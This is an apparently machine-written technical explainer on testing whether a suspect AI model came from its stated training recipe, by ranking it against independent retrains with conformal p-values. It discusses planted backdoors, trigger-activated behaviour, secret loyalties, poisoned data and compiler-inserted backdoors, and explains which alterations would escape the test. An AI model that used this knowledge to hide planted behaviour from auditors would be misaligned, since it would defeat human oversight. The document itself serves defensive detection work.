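# Testing whether a suspect AI model comes from the same distribution as independent retrains

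## The question the test answers

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, its weights, which a training program adjusts step by step using a body of data. The weights don't record where they came from, but whoever hands over the model can supply a *stated recipe*, which consists of the data, the code, the architecture (the layout of the network) and the settings of the training run. A tester can check this recipe by training several more models with it, each with fresh random choices, and then using a statistical test to judge whether the model in question, the *suspect model*, looks like one more of them or like the product of something else.

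The need arises when somebody suspects that the recipe leaves something out. Suppose a company is about to deploy a model, has the data and code on file, and learns that an intruder had access to its training cluster for a week. The weights might carry a *planted behaviour*, one that someone put there deliberately and that the stated recipe would not produce. It might lie dormant until a *trigger*, some particular feature of the input, switches it on. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note, lists several ways in. An attacker can slip untracked examples into the training data, or swap a deployed model for one with other weights, and the model then serves a third party's interests all the time or only after a password. Forethought recommends audits of the finished model, both of its behaviour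 and of its internals, and guesses that behavioural audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today but might not keep doing so as models improve. Auditors of that kind look for something bad. The retraining test looks for something the recipe cannot account for, so the tester need not guess what the attacker wanted. (The tester does still have to compare the models on inputs where the planted behaviour leaves some trace.)

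Software security faced this problem decades ago with compilers, the programs that translate human-readable source code into executable files. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts malicious code into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, while all the source code stays clean. He tried it on another group at Bell Labs, subverting the login program to gain control and the disassembler to hide the change, and according to Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), nobody ever detected it. In Wheeler's countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, the tester takes a second compiler from another source and uses it to compile the source code of the suspect compiler's parent, the compiler that supposedly produced the suspect. The tester then uses the result to compile the suspect's own source code and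 compares the output with the suspect bit for bit. The two parent executables may differ greatly, but they do the same job, so their outputs should match exactly. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proves this under stated assumptions and applies the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

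In diverse double-compiling, a match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that quietly added telemetry calls to people's programs, which the method would typically not detect. The proof assumes, among other things, that the parent compiler is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. Wheeler mentions in passing that if a compiler is not deterministic, running the process several times could help in some cases. Neural networks are one of the nondeterministic cases where this could help.

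### Why files from the same recipe differ

Training is designed to start from random weights and go through the data in a random order. A number called the *seed* determines both, so running the same recipe with two different seeds produces different weights.

Repeating the seed usually does not help either, because computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the terms. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, since each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A graphics processor splits its sums over thousands of parallel lanes in a pattern that depends on the hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes: some chips round once where others round twice, some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero, and the same seed yields different random numbers on different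 makers' chips. Different random numbers make two runs diverge immediately, whereas rounding differences start in the last digits and grow over the run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a one-billion-parameter model from its own seed and bit-identical starting weights. The reruns matched the original in which harmful prompts they refused only slightly better than runs from other seeds did.

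Exact replay is still possible if the developer prepares for it. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, forced every operation into a fixed order while training OPEN-1B, so that anyone can rerun a single training step on ordinary hardware and compare the results bit for bit. They put the cost at about five times that of optimised ordinary training, though this may fall. *CertiSum* (2026) reports bit-identical training across AMD and NVIDIA processors, often at higher speed than training in a common 16-bit format, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of the large model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic end to end. A tester who has a run of this kind, with its records, should replay it, because replay can expose a change to a single training example and needs no statistics.

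Most suspect models come from runs that nobody prepared in this way, so the tester has to ask a weaker question. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) formulate this question in *SciCheck* for verifying scientific work. Honest runs produce different, equally valid weights, so a verifier can only judge whether a run looks like a genuine run of the procedure. Their experiments used networks of at most 500,000 parameters. Their verifier also had statistics recorded at every training step, whereas the test described here starts from the finished model.

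### The null hypothesis

Write R for the stated recipe and s for everything random in a run, which includes the seed and also the rounding noise that no seed controls. Each s gives a model M = R(s), and because s varies at random, R(s) has a probability distribution over possible models. Call that distribution P. A *reference retrain* is a model Mᵢ = R(sᵢ) that the tester trains with its own independent sᵢ, and n of these make up the *reference ensemble* M₁, …, Mₙ. With M₀ for the suspect, the null hypothesis is:

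H₀: M₀ is a single draw from P, independent of M₁, …, Mₙ.

The alternative hypothesis is that the suspect model has some other origin. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) allows for the same irreducible noise in its definition of a protocol for proving which data produced a model. The verifier must accept an honest account with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δs are small.

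H₀ can be false even if nobody tampered with the model. If the developer trained thirty models and released the best, the suspect is the best of thirty draws, and a sound test may reject H₀. Including the selection step in the recipe and applying it to the references too fixes this. H₀ can also be true when the model has a backdoor, because R contains whatever the recipe contains. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023) presents backdoors that are built into the network's architecture and survive retraining. If the stated recipe includes such an architecture, every reference retrain can inherit the backdoor, and H₀ is true.

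In a hypothetical example, a tester retrains a model 19 times to produce references, asks the references and the suspect the same 1,000 shopping questions, and counts how often each model recommends a certain brand. The tester had decided beforehand to treat only high counts as suspicious. The references' counts range from 31 to 58, and the suspect's count is 74.

Under H₀ the twenty models are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Ignoring ties, each model is therefore equally likely to have the top score, so the suspect has it with probability 1/20, or 0.05. This is the *p-value*, the probability under H₀ of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the suspect is honest, which also depends on how common tampering is.

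The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that the test rejects a model honestly trained by the stated recipe. If the tester rejects whenever the p-value is at most α, a valid p-value keeps that rate at or below α:

Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α under H₀.

*Power* is the probability that the test rejects a model altered in a specified way, so it depends on the alteration. Suppose the tester trains the brand preference into forty more models and the test rejects thirty of them. The estimated power against that alteration is 75%. If the preference instead appears only after a trigger that none of the 1,000 questions contains, and the alteration changes nothing else, the test rejects the altered model about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an unaltered model.

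A test based on exchangeability requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) also compares a suspect model with a group of other models, to determine whether it was trained on a particular image generator's output, but it uses Grubbs' test for outliers, which assumes normally distributed scores. The choice of score still strongly affects the test's power, since a wide spread among honest retrains can hide an alteration. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation between seeds of 0.1% for accuracy on the ImageNet image collection but 28.8% for certified robustness, a measure of how reliably a network provably keeps its answer under small changes to the input.

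### Identity, likeness and origin

Three questions about a suspect model are easy to confuse: whether it is identical to another model, whether it behaves like another model, and whether a given recipe produced it.

A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) shows whether two model files are identical. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that supplies training data and sends the hash of the approved weights to the computing provider, which refuses to deploy any others. Developers who run models on their own hardware escape this check, so the trust tests for similarity instead, by sending secret inputs to the deployed model and checking that its output probabilities match the approved model's within a tolerance. Both checks require an approved model for comparison, which a tester who doubts the origin of the only existing copy doesn't have.

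The questions can also have different answers for the same model. An honest retrain almost always fails the identity check and may fail a strict likeness check. A model trained to imitate an honest model's answers can pass a loose likeness check even though its training didn't follow the recipe. A model with a planted behaviour can pass too, as long as the test inputs don't contain the trigger.

Another related question is whether two models began from independent random initial weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests this using the models' final weights. Under assumptions about architecture and training, the test gives exact p-values by simulating exchangeable copies of each model, and it correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of public models. But a poisoned model trained from scratch is as independent of the references as an honestly trained one,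 so testing for independence cannot show which recipe was used.

The retraining test checks whether a suspect model came from its stated training recipe, but it can only give evidence against that origin. Choi and colleagues require an ideal protocol to ensure that no developer can find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights. Comparing distributions gives no such assurance, because two different recipes may produce models that overlap in everything the tester measures. Passing the test therefore means only that the stated recipe could have produced the suspect.

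### What the tester needs

The tester first needs a training recipe complete enough to run. Donaghy and colleagues sort models into tiers by how much their makers disclose, and these tiers show who could carry out the test. Outsiders can attempt it on models such as OLMo and Pythia, whose makers publish the data and code along with the weights. They cannot attempt it on Qwen or DeepSeek, whose makers publish the weights but not all of the training data. For closed models, the test could be run by the developer or by a regulator to whom the developer discloses the recipe.

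Compute is the harder requirement. Choi and colleagues reject fully rerunning each model's training even once as a routine check, because a government would have to spend as much on audits as all AI developers together spend on training. A test with nineteen reference models needs nineteen reruns, so the full procedure is practical only for small models, short late stages of training, and the rare large model for which someone will pay.

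Access to the suspect then determines what the tester can compare. The inputs used for the comparison are the *probe set*.

| Access to the suspect | What the tester can compare |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Answers, or output probabilities where the interface gives them, on the probe set |
| Internal activations | Also how the model represents the probe inputs at each layer |
| Weights | Also the weights themselves, and any activations the tester cares to compute |
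| Weights, checkpoints and training records | Also short stretches of the original run, by rerunning them from a saved state |

Comparing weights directly is of limited use because two honest retrains can place the same internal feature at different positions in the network. Weights are useful mostly because they let the tester compute everything else. A tester who has access only to outputs may need more queries. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that use only a suspect model's output to check whether someone built it on the tester's own model, but these tests need either many tokens of text or a collection of retrained models.

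The weights may also differ from what users run. *ImpNet* (2022) applies Thompson's attack to machine learning. The compiler that turns a trained network into machine code inserts the backdoor, so a tester who examines the weights finds nothing. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* concludes that trusting a model requires assurance about the whole chain that produced it. A tester should at least record whether the suspect is a file of weights or a running service.

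### The procedure in order

1. Train the references by the stated recipe, with fresh seeds, in numbers that allow a p-value small enough to act on. With 19 references, a test like the one in the example can never go below 0.05.
2. Choose a distance between models, and the probe set, before looking at the suspect. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs internally, can supply one. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions, does the same for outputs.
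3. Compute the p-value from where the suspect's distance ranks among those of the references.
4. Measure power by planting known behaviours in further models, the *positive controls*, and running the same test on each.
5. Interpret the p-value together with the power. After a rejection, look for innocent differences such as another software version before alleging sabotage. After a pass, rule out only those alterations that the test caught reliably in the positive controls.

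## Training the reference models

The tester uses the reference ensemble to estimate how much honest models differ. The test works only if that variation matches the variation in the developer's own process, so the references must vary in every way an honest suspect could have, and in no other way.

### Sources of variation

Most recipes leave four things to chance: the *initial weights*, the *data order*, *data augmentation*, and *hardware and library noise*. The seed sets the initial weights and the data order. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with software that shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a new seed produces new sequences as well as a new order. A tester who reshuffles already packed sequences misses part of that variation. Data augmentation means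 random changes to the training examples, such as cropping or mirroring a picture. Hardware and library noise is the rounding noise described earlier.

The tester holds fixed whatever the developer recorded and samples the rest. If the records include the library version, every reference model uses that version. If they show only that the run used one of two kinds of chip, the tester should train some reference models on each kind.

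Reusing a recorded seed would also follow the rule, but reruns by Chang and colleagues suggest doing so helps little. Fresh seeds are valid too, as long as the developer did not try several seeds and keep the best.

### Ensembles that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose the tester starts every reference from the same initial weights, while the suspect started from others. Write T for the score that the test uses and W for the initial weights. The variance of T over honest runs splits into two parts:

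Var(T) = E[Var(T | W)] + Var(E[T | W]).

Scores vary among runs that share their initial weights, and the average score also changes from one set of initial weights to another. The reference models all share their initial weights, so their scores show only the first kind of variation. The suspect's score reflects both, so an independently trained suspect looks more unusual than it is.

The effect can be large. Suppose the second part makes up three quarters of the variance, the scores follow a bell curve, and the tester has many references and rejects any suspect outside their middle 95%. The intended false-alarm rate is 5%, but the actual rate is about 46%.

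Reference models that vary too much usually lower the test's power. In the earlier shopping example, the suspect's count of 74 stood out because no reference went above 58. If the tester had trained the references on several different mixtures of data, although the recipe names only one, their counts might have ranged from 20 to 90, and 74 would have looked ordinary.

Using a wider range of training settings does not reliably prevent false alarms either. Suppose nineteen references and an honest suspect are spread evenly over five learning rates, with four models at each rate. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.) If the score rises steeply with the learning rate and the suspect has the highest rate, its chance of getting the top score is one in four. A tester who assumed that all twenty models were exchangeable would put that chance at one in twenty.

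### How far honest runs differ

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured the contributions of initial weights and data order separately. They trained a 300-million-parameter language model on 200 million tokens, five times in each of three settings, and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
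|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources had added up, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Each source alone seems to produce most of the spread, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of instability had the same effect. But five runs give only a rough estimate. Assuming the usual bell curve, the 95% interval around 0.0082 runs from about 0.005 to 0.024, so we can't tell from these figures which source matters more.

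Varying only one source may not be enough. If the point estimates are right, references that share their initial weights show only 77% of the variance, and the calculation above then gives a false-alarm rate of about 12% instead of 5%. Varying both sources requires no extra training runs, since the tester has to train every reference anyway.

Comparing losses also misses much of the difference between models. The spread of 0.0082 is roughly 0.2% of the loss that Kim and colleagues' fitted curve gives for a model of this size, but individual answers vary far more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of models that differed only in their seeds, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance-level agreement. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5, although accuracy was generally consistent across seeds.

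Some behaviours vary widely between retrains even when accuracy does not. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. They then trained five small classifiers on top of each run to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy varied little between runs, at 62.6 ± 1.2%. But the bias correlation, which measures how closely a model's pairing of pronouns with occupations follows the actual share of men and women in those jobs, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

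The bias correlation, averaged over each seed's five classifiers, was 0.45 ± 0.11 across seeds. Randomness in the classifiers explains only part of that variation. When Sellam and colleagues drew random sets of five classifiers from the whole pool, regardless of seed, the averages varied by 0.05.

They then trained 25 classifiers on each of five BERT runs. Seed 1 differed from the other four, so they compared it with seed 0. The correlations were 0.571 and 0.368, a difference of 0.203 with p = 0.009, even though both runs followed the same recipe. The small p-value is evidence that these two models differ, but not that they came from different recipes. A tester who compares a suspect with a single reference this way will accuse honest developers.

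The same experiments show how seed variation can hide a deliberate change. Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell by 0.162 (p = 0.001). The fall was clear because they had 25 models before and after the change, whereas someone testing a suspect has one model and no earlier version of it. The fall is about one and a half times the spread between seeds. If the scores followed a bell curve with that spread before and after the change, a test for low values with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 43% of the changed models.

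The amount of variation also depends on the recipe. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks from 40 seeds on each of several tasks and used summary statistics of the weights to sort each run into stages. All 40 runs of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, went through the same stages in the same order. When a small network was trained on addition modulo 113, some runs learned the task thousands of epochs (passes through the data) before others. If a recipe stops training after the first runs have learned the task but before the last ones have, some honest models will be able to do it and others will not.

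The difference came from the training recipes, not the tasks. Hu and colleagues made the image runs diverge by removing two standard components that stabilise training, and they made the arithmetic runs more alike by stabilising their training. A tester therefore cannot apply a spread measured on one recipe to another, even when both train a model for the same task.

### Outlier runs

An honestly trained model can also be an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs to the existing Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was generally stable, but two of the ten runs at the largest size, seeds 3 and 4, finished more than two standard deviations from the average accuracy for their size, while no run at the smaller sizes did.

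Both outlier runs had spikes in their training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues also used the method of Hu and colleagues to sort the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) into five stages. Normal runs passed through the stages in order, but the outliers skipped one and later returned to an earlier one. They departed from the normal order well before their benchmark scores fell.

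The tester should discard a reference model whose training went wrong only under a rule that the developer also followed, such as restarting after a loss spike of a certain size. That rule is then part of the stated recipe. If a fifth of the runs that follow the recipe go wrong, a suspect trained by the same recipe may have gone wrong too, and it would look like an outlier if the tester kept only the successful references.

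Keeping bad runs makes an altered suspect harder to detect, especially if the score is a general measure of how far a model lies from the others. Suppose four of nineteen references are broken. An altered suspect that lies further out than every healthy reference, but not as far as the broken ones, ranks fifth of twenty, which gives a p-value of 0.25. Finding out the developer's restart rule may therefore improve the test more than training a few extra references.

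Stopping bad runs early would save compute, but the evidence so far suggests that they are hard to identify early. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably from the stages.

### Contamination that every run shares

The reference models can inherit planted behaviour through anything they share with the suspect, not only its architecture. When they do, the test is no more likely to flag the suspect than to raise a false alarm on a clean model.

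The pronoun experiment suggests how readily a change in the training data affects independent runs. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text, and their average bias correlation was 0.192, compared with 0.423 for the original models. These runs also hid fewer words per sequence during training, so the altered text may not account for the whole difference. The change affected a broad statistical pattern, and a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger might be inherited less reliably. The middle column of the table below is therefore based on reasoning, not measurement.

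| Where the planted behaviour comes from | Would ordinary retrains inherit it? | What the tester must replace |
|---|---|---|
| A swap or edit of the model file after training | No | Nothing |
| Examples that entered the run but not the records | No | Nothing, if the records themselves are intact |
| The recorded training data | Probably | The data, gathered again from other sources |
| A teacher model that wrote or graded training examples | Probably | The teacher and everything it produced |
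| The starting checkpoint | Probably | The checkpoint, trained again from fresh initial weights |
| A library, compiler or driver | Probably, if the references run on it | That software, taken from an independent supplier |
| The training code or the architecture | Probably | The code or design, rebuilt from a description that someone has checked |

An intruder who secretly adds examples to a training run may also add them to the stored dataset. The tester should therefore use a copy of the dataset that was saved before the intrusion, or one that matches a hash recorded before then. For the same reason, the tester should train the reference models on machines the intruder could not reach.

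Replacing a teacher model does not help if the tester keeps the old teacher's examples. Two teachers from different companies may also have learned from the same third model, in which case neither is an independent check on the other.

The test might detect some poisoned data even though every retrain uses it. Forethought describes an attacker who copies a model partway through training, gives the copy a secret loyalty, and computes the difference between the two sets of weights. The attacker then looks for harmless-seeming examples that push the original model in that direction. Because these examples are chosen for one particular set of weights, a retrain from other initial weights might not acquire the loyalty, and the suspect would then differ from the retrains. This is conjecture, and Forethought proposes the attack only as a research question.

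Replacing a component also breaks the rule about varying nothing else, and the original BERT model shows how much this can matter. Sellam and colleagues tried to reproduce it but could not get its exact training data, so they used a newer version of the same two collections. They also trained on long sequences from the start. After one million steps, the training length reported for the original, the reproductions matched it on SQuAD, a reading test, but trailed it on GLUE, a set of language tasks. After two million steps, they matched it on GLUE but beat it on the second version of SQuAD by 1.9 to 2.9 points (p < 0.001). Sellam and colleagues describe the original as an apparent outlier among its reproductions, so a tester who used them as references could have rejected an honest model.

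Suppose the tester gathers one new dataset, trains nineteen references on it with different seeds, and finds that the suspect differs from all of them. The cause might be a planted behaviour in the old data the suspect was trained on, or just an ordinary difference between the two datasets. Adding more seeds can't settle which, because references trained on the same dataset don't show how much honest datasets vary. To get a p-value for the old dataset, the tester would need to train references on many independently gathered datasets and rank the old one among them.

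A cheaper approach is to train one group of references with the old component and another with the replacement. If every model in the first group favours a certain brand and none in the second does, the old component is worth inspecting closely, even without a p-value. Replacing one component at a time also shows where to look for the source of a difference, but someone still has to judge whether the difference is innocent.

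### Full and partial retraining

Full retrains from fresh initial weights can expose tampering at any stage of the original run, as long as the tampering detectably changes the model's results on the probe set and the references don't inherit it from a shared component. Each BERT run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, so nineteen references would take about 33,000 chip-hours.

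Smaller models cost far less to train, but they are not draws from the suspect's recipe, so the tester cannot simply rank the suspect among them. A tester could still use small ensembles to choose a probe set or find out which sources of randomness matter. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how linguistic information develops inside their models, and the trajectories correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 between sizes. However, small models may understate how much honest retrains vary, since the outlier runs appeared only at 410 million parameters. They also cannot reveal a planted behaviour that only a larger model is capable of.

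The tester can retrain only the last stage if the suspect's own starting checkpoint for that stage is available. The null hypothesis is then only that the last stage followed the recipe, given this checkpoint. Honest runs that start from the same checkpoint differ less, which makes tampering in the last stage easier to detect, but the test misses anything already in the checkpoint.

Sellam and colleagues measured how much variation this choice removes by comparing pairs of models that differed only in fine-tuning with pairs that also differed in pre-training. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the first kind of pair disagreed on 6.4% of examples and the second on 9.9%. On a harder set designed to defeat shortcuts, the figures were 11.7% and 18.1%. Across their classification tasks, repeating only the fine-tuning reproduced between 65% and 95% of the full disagreement.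 If the suspect's own checkpoint is missing and the tester starts the references from another one, the ensemble is too narrow and false alarms rise.

*Replicated segments* are short stretches of training that the tester reruns from a saved checkpoint, to see whether the next saved checkpoint looks like another rerun. This is possible only if the developer kept checkpoints and can show that they are genuine. Van der Wal and colleagues saved one every 1,000 steps for most of the run, which divides it into 143 stretches. Rerunning ten of them nineteen times each takes about as much compute as 1.3 full runs. But if an attacker tampered with a single stretch, ten stretches chosen at random have only a 7% chance of including it. Knowing the dates of an intrusion improves the odds, because the tester can concentrate on those dates. The method also misses any tampering already present in the first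 checkpoint, and an attacker who spreads a change thinly over the whole run may alter each stretch too little to stand out from the noise.

The models in published ensembles are small by current standards. The largest suite in Van der Wal and colleagues' 2025 review of earlier multi-seed suites has ten language models with seven billion parameters each, which Madaan and colleagues trained on 210 billion tokens in 2024. Its checkpoints were not public at the time of the review. The seed-variance figures above come from models of at most 410 million parameters, so a tester with a frontier model would have to measure the variation among honest retrains from scratch.

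## Turning distances between models into a p-value

Once the tester has trained n references, the pool contains n + 1 models, the suspect and n references, and the tester needs a rule for deciding whether the suspect is an outlier. The rule below works with any distance d(Mᵢ, Mⱼ) between two models, such as one based on CKA or MMD.

### The rank test

1. Pool the suspect M₀ with the references M₁, …, Mₙ and compute the distance between every pair.
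2. Give every model a score, its mean distance to all the others: Tᵢ = (1/n) Σ d(Mᵢ, Mⱼ), where the sum runs over all j ≠ i.
3. Count the models whose score is at least the suspect's, including the suspect itself, and divide by n + 1: p = #{i : Tᵢ ≥ T₀} / (n + 1).
4. Reject if p ≤ α.

*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives the same procedure in general form. Conformal prediction methods turn any measure of how unusual an item is compared with others into a statement with a guaranteed error rate.

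In this example with invented distances, a tester has 19 references. The suspect's distances to them range from 0.27 to 0.36, with a mean of 0.310. The table shows how the scores are calculated for the suspect and three of the references.

| Model | Distance to the suspect | Sum of distances to the other references | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring reference | 0.27 | 3.28 | 0.187 |
| Middle reference | 0.31 | 3.96 | 0.225 |
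| Highest-scoring reference | 0.36 | 4.81 | 0.272 |
| Suspect | – | 5.89 | 0.310 |

No reference scores as high as the suspect, so the count in step 3 is one and p = 1/20 = 0.05. If two references had scored at least as high, p would be 3/20 = 0.15. The size of the gap doesn't affect p, so a suspect with a score of 0.90 would also get 0.05.

### Why any distance gives a valid test

Under H₀ the n + 1 models are exchangeable, like the twenty in the shopping example. The tester computes every score by the same formula, so relabelling the models relabels the scores in the same way and changes nothing else. As Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, shows, scores of this kind are exchangeable too, and exchangeable numbers are equally likely to fall in any order. The suspect is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, and without ties

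Pr(p ≤ k/(n + 1)) = k/(n + 1) for k = 1, …, n + 1.

The argument holds for any distance. Even random noise gives a valid test, but a useless one, because it rejects altered models no more often than unaltered ones. Ties can only raise the p-value, because every tied reference counts against rejection. *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (2026) proves that the p-value stays valid with ties.

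The test is valid only if the tester treats the suspect exactly like every other model. A natural mistake is to measure how far each model's score lies from the average of the references' scores, which includes every reference but not the suspect. Kuchibhotla uses this kind of centring as an example of a step that destroys exchangeability. With two references, for example, both lie equally far from their midpoint, and a suspect from the same distribution lies further from it whenever its score is the highest or lowest of the three, which happens two times in three. If the tester averages all three scores instead, such a suspect lies furthest out only one time in three, as it should. With 19 references the error is much smaller, but including the suspect in the average avoids it and takes no extra work.

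The tester can still use an asymmetric statistic by recomputing it with the models in other positions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the p-value in this general case as the share of all (n + 1)! orderings of the items that give a statistic at least as large as the observed one. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that only the data need to be exchangeable, and that a symmetric score just simplifies the computation. If the order of the references doesn't affect the statistic, the tester can compute it just n + 1 times, treating each model as the suspect once.

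The tester may also want to tune the distance, for instance by choosing the layer at which honest retrains agree most. Kuchibhotla describes a safe way to do this by splitting the data. A tester with 40 references could tune the distance on 21 of them and then rank the suspect among the remaining 19. The drawback is that this leaves fewer references for the ranking. The tester can also tune on altered models they trained as positive controls, which uses up no references.

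### The smallest possible p-value

The count always includes the suspect itself, so with n references, p can never fall below 1/(n + 1). Rejecting at level α therefore requires at least 1/α − 1 references.

| References | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

Nine references can never reject at 5%, however strange the suspect is. Nineteen just can, and a 1% test needs 99.

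Leaving the suspect out of the count can raise the false-alarm rate above the chosen threshold α. A tester who does this reports a p-value of b/n, where b is the number of the n references that score at least as high as the suspect, so the p-value is zero when the suspect scores highest. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found the equivalent error in many genomics papers and software packages. Under H₀, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n, so a test that rejects when b/n ≤ α has a false-alarm rate of (⌊nα⌋ + 1)/(n + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With nine references, that rate is at least 10%, however small α is. With twenty references and α = 5%, it is 9.5%.

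The error does more harm when someone runs many tests. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. About 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no later correction for the number of tests can remove them. The correct formula is (b + 1)/(n + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that the extra 1 counts the observed arrangement of the data, which belongs in the comparison along with the random ones, and in the retraining test it counts the suspect model.

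Some ensemble sizes are wasteful because they leave the true false-alarm rate below the chosen level α. With n references, the rate is ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), the lower bound that *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives for p-values of this type. With 30 references and α = 5%, a suspect must rank above all of them to be rejected, so the rate is 1/31, or 3.2%. The tester needs at least 39 references to reject a suspect that ranks second. For a 5% test, the efficient sizes are 19, 39, 59 and so on.

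Studies of training data have the same limit. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measures how well various attacks can identify which texts the language model OLMo 2 saw in training. To hold false positives to 1%, it sets a threshold using texts the model had not seen. For groups with fewer than 100 such texts, the threshold is the largest score among them.

The 5% guarantee is also an average over ensembles, and a particular ensemble can have a higher false-alarm rate. If the 19 references happen to lie close together, an honest suspect will beat them all more often than one time in twenty. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculate how much the rate varies between ensembles when each item is scored independently of the others. If a tester rejects only suspects that beat all n references, the chance that an ensemble's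 false-alarm rate exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ. With 19 references, the rate has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 10%. To be 90% confident that the rate is at most 5%, a tester needs 45 references.

A guarantee that holds on average over ensembles is usually enough for a single suspect. It is less reassuring for a regulator who checks dozens of suspects against one ensemble. The p-values in that case depend on one another because they share the same references. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence causes too many false alarms in Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values into one test of a whole group. With three times as many suspects as references, the false alarm rate approaches 20.5% instead of 5% as both numbers grow. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of honest models among those rejected, still works on average over ensembles.

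### A test for normally distributed scores

A tester who can afford only nine references may prefer a test with a stronger assumption. Suppose each model gets a single score X that does not depend on the other models in the pool, such as its loss or the number of times it recommends a brand. Its distance to one extra retrain, which the tester keeps out of the ensemble, would also do. If honest scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

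t = (X₀ − X̄) / (s √(1 + 1/n))

follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where X̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n references. The 1 under the root stands for the suspect's own variation, and the 1/n for the error in estimating the mean. For n = 9 the two-sided 5% limit of the t distribution is 2.306, so the tester rejects a suspect more than 2.306 × √(10/9) ≈ 2.4 standard deviations from the mean. The mean distances used in the rank test do not qualify, because each of them depends on every model in the pool.

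Assuming that the scores are normally distributed makes small p-values possible with few references. If the suspect lies five standard deviations from the mean of nine references, the t-test gives p ≈ 0.0015, whereas the rank test can't go below 0.10. With more references, and scores that are in fact normal, the two methods can agree closely. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* applies both to 19 numbers that students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber recorded in 1900, each the number of times a particular ball came up in 100 draws from an urn. Both methods give a 95% prediction interval of 10 to 23 for the next count, which was 16.

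Two shortcuts wrongly flag too many models that come from the same distribution as the references. The first treats the estimated mean and standard deviation as exact and rejects any suspect more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. With nine references, this gives a false-alarm rate of 10%, not 5%. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they compare one patient with a few healthy people. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person who tastes words, therefore uses the t-test and warns that such z-scores overstate abnormality when the comparison group has fewer than 50 people. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* uses a z-score to compare a model with retrains on reshuffled data, because exact p-values would take many more retrains, and reports how far the approximate p-values differ from exact ones. The second shortcut checks whether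 the suspect falls inside a confidence interval for the recipe's average score. That interval narrows as references are added, but the scores of individual models vary as much as before. With 25 references, about 69% of suspects from the same distribution would fall outside the 95% interval.

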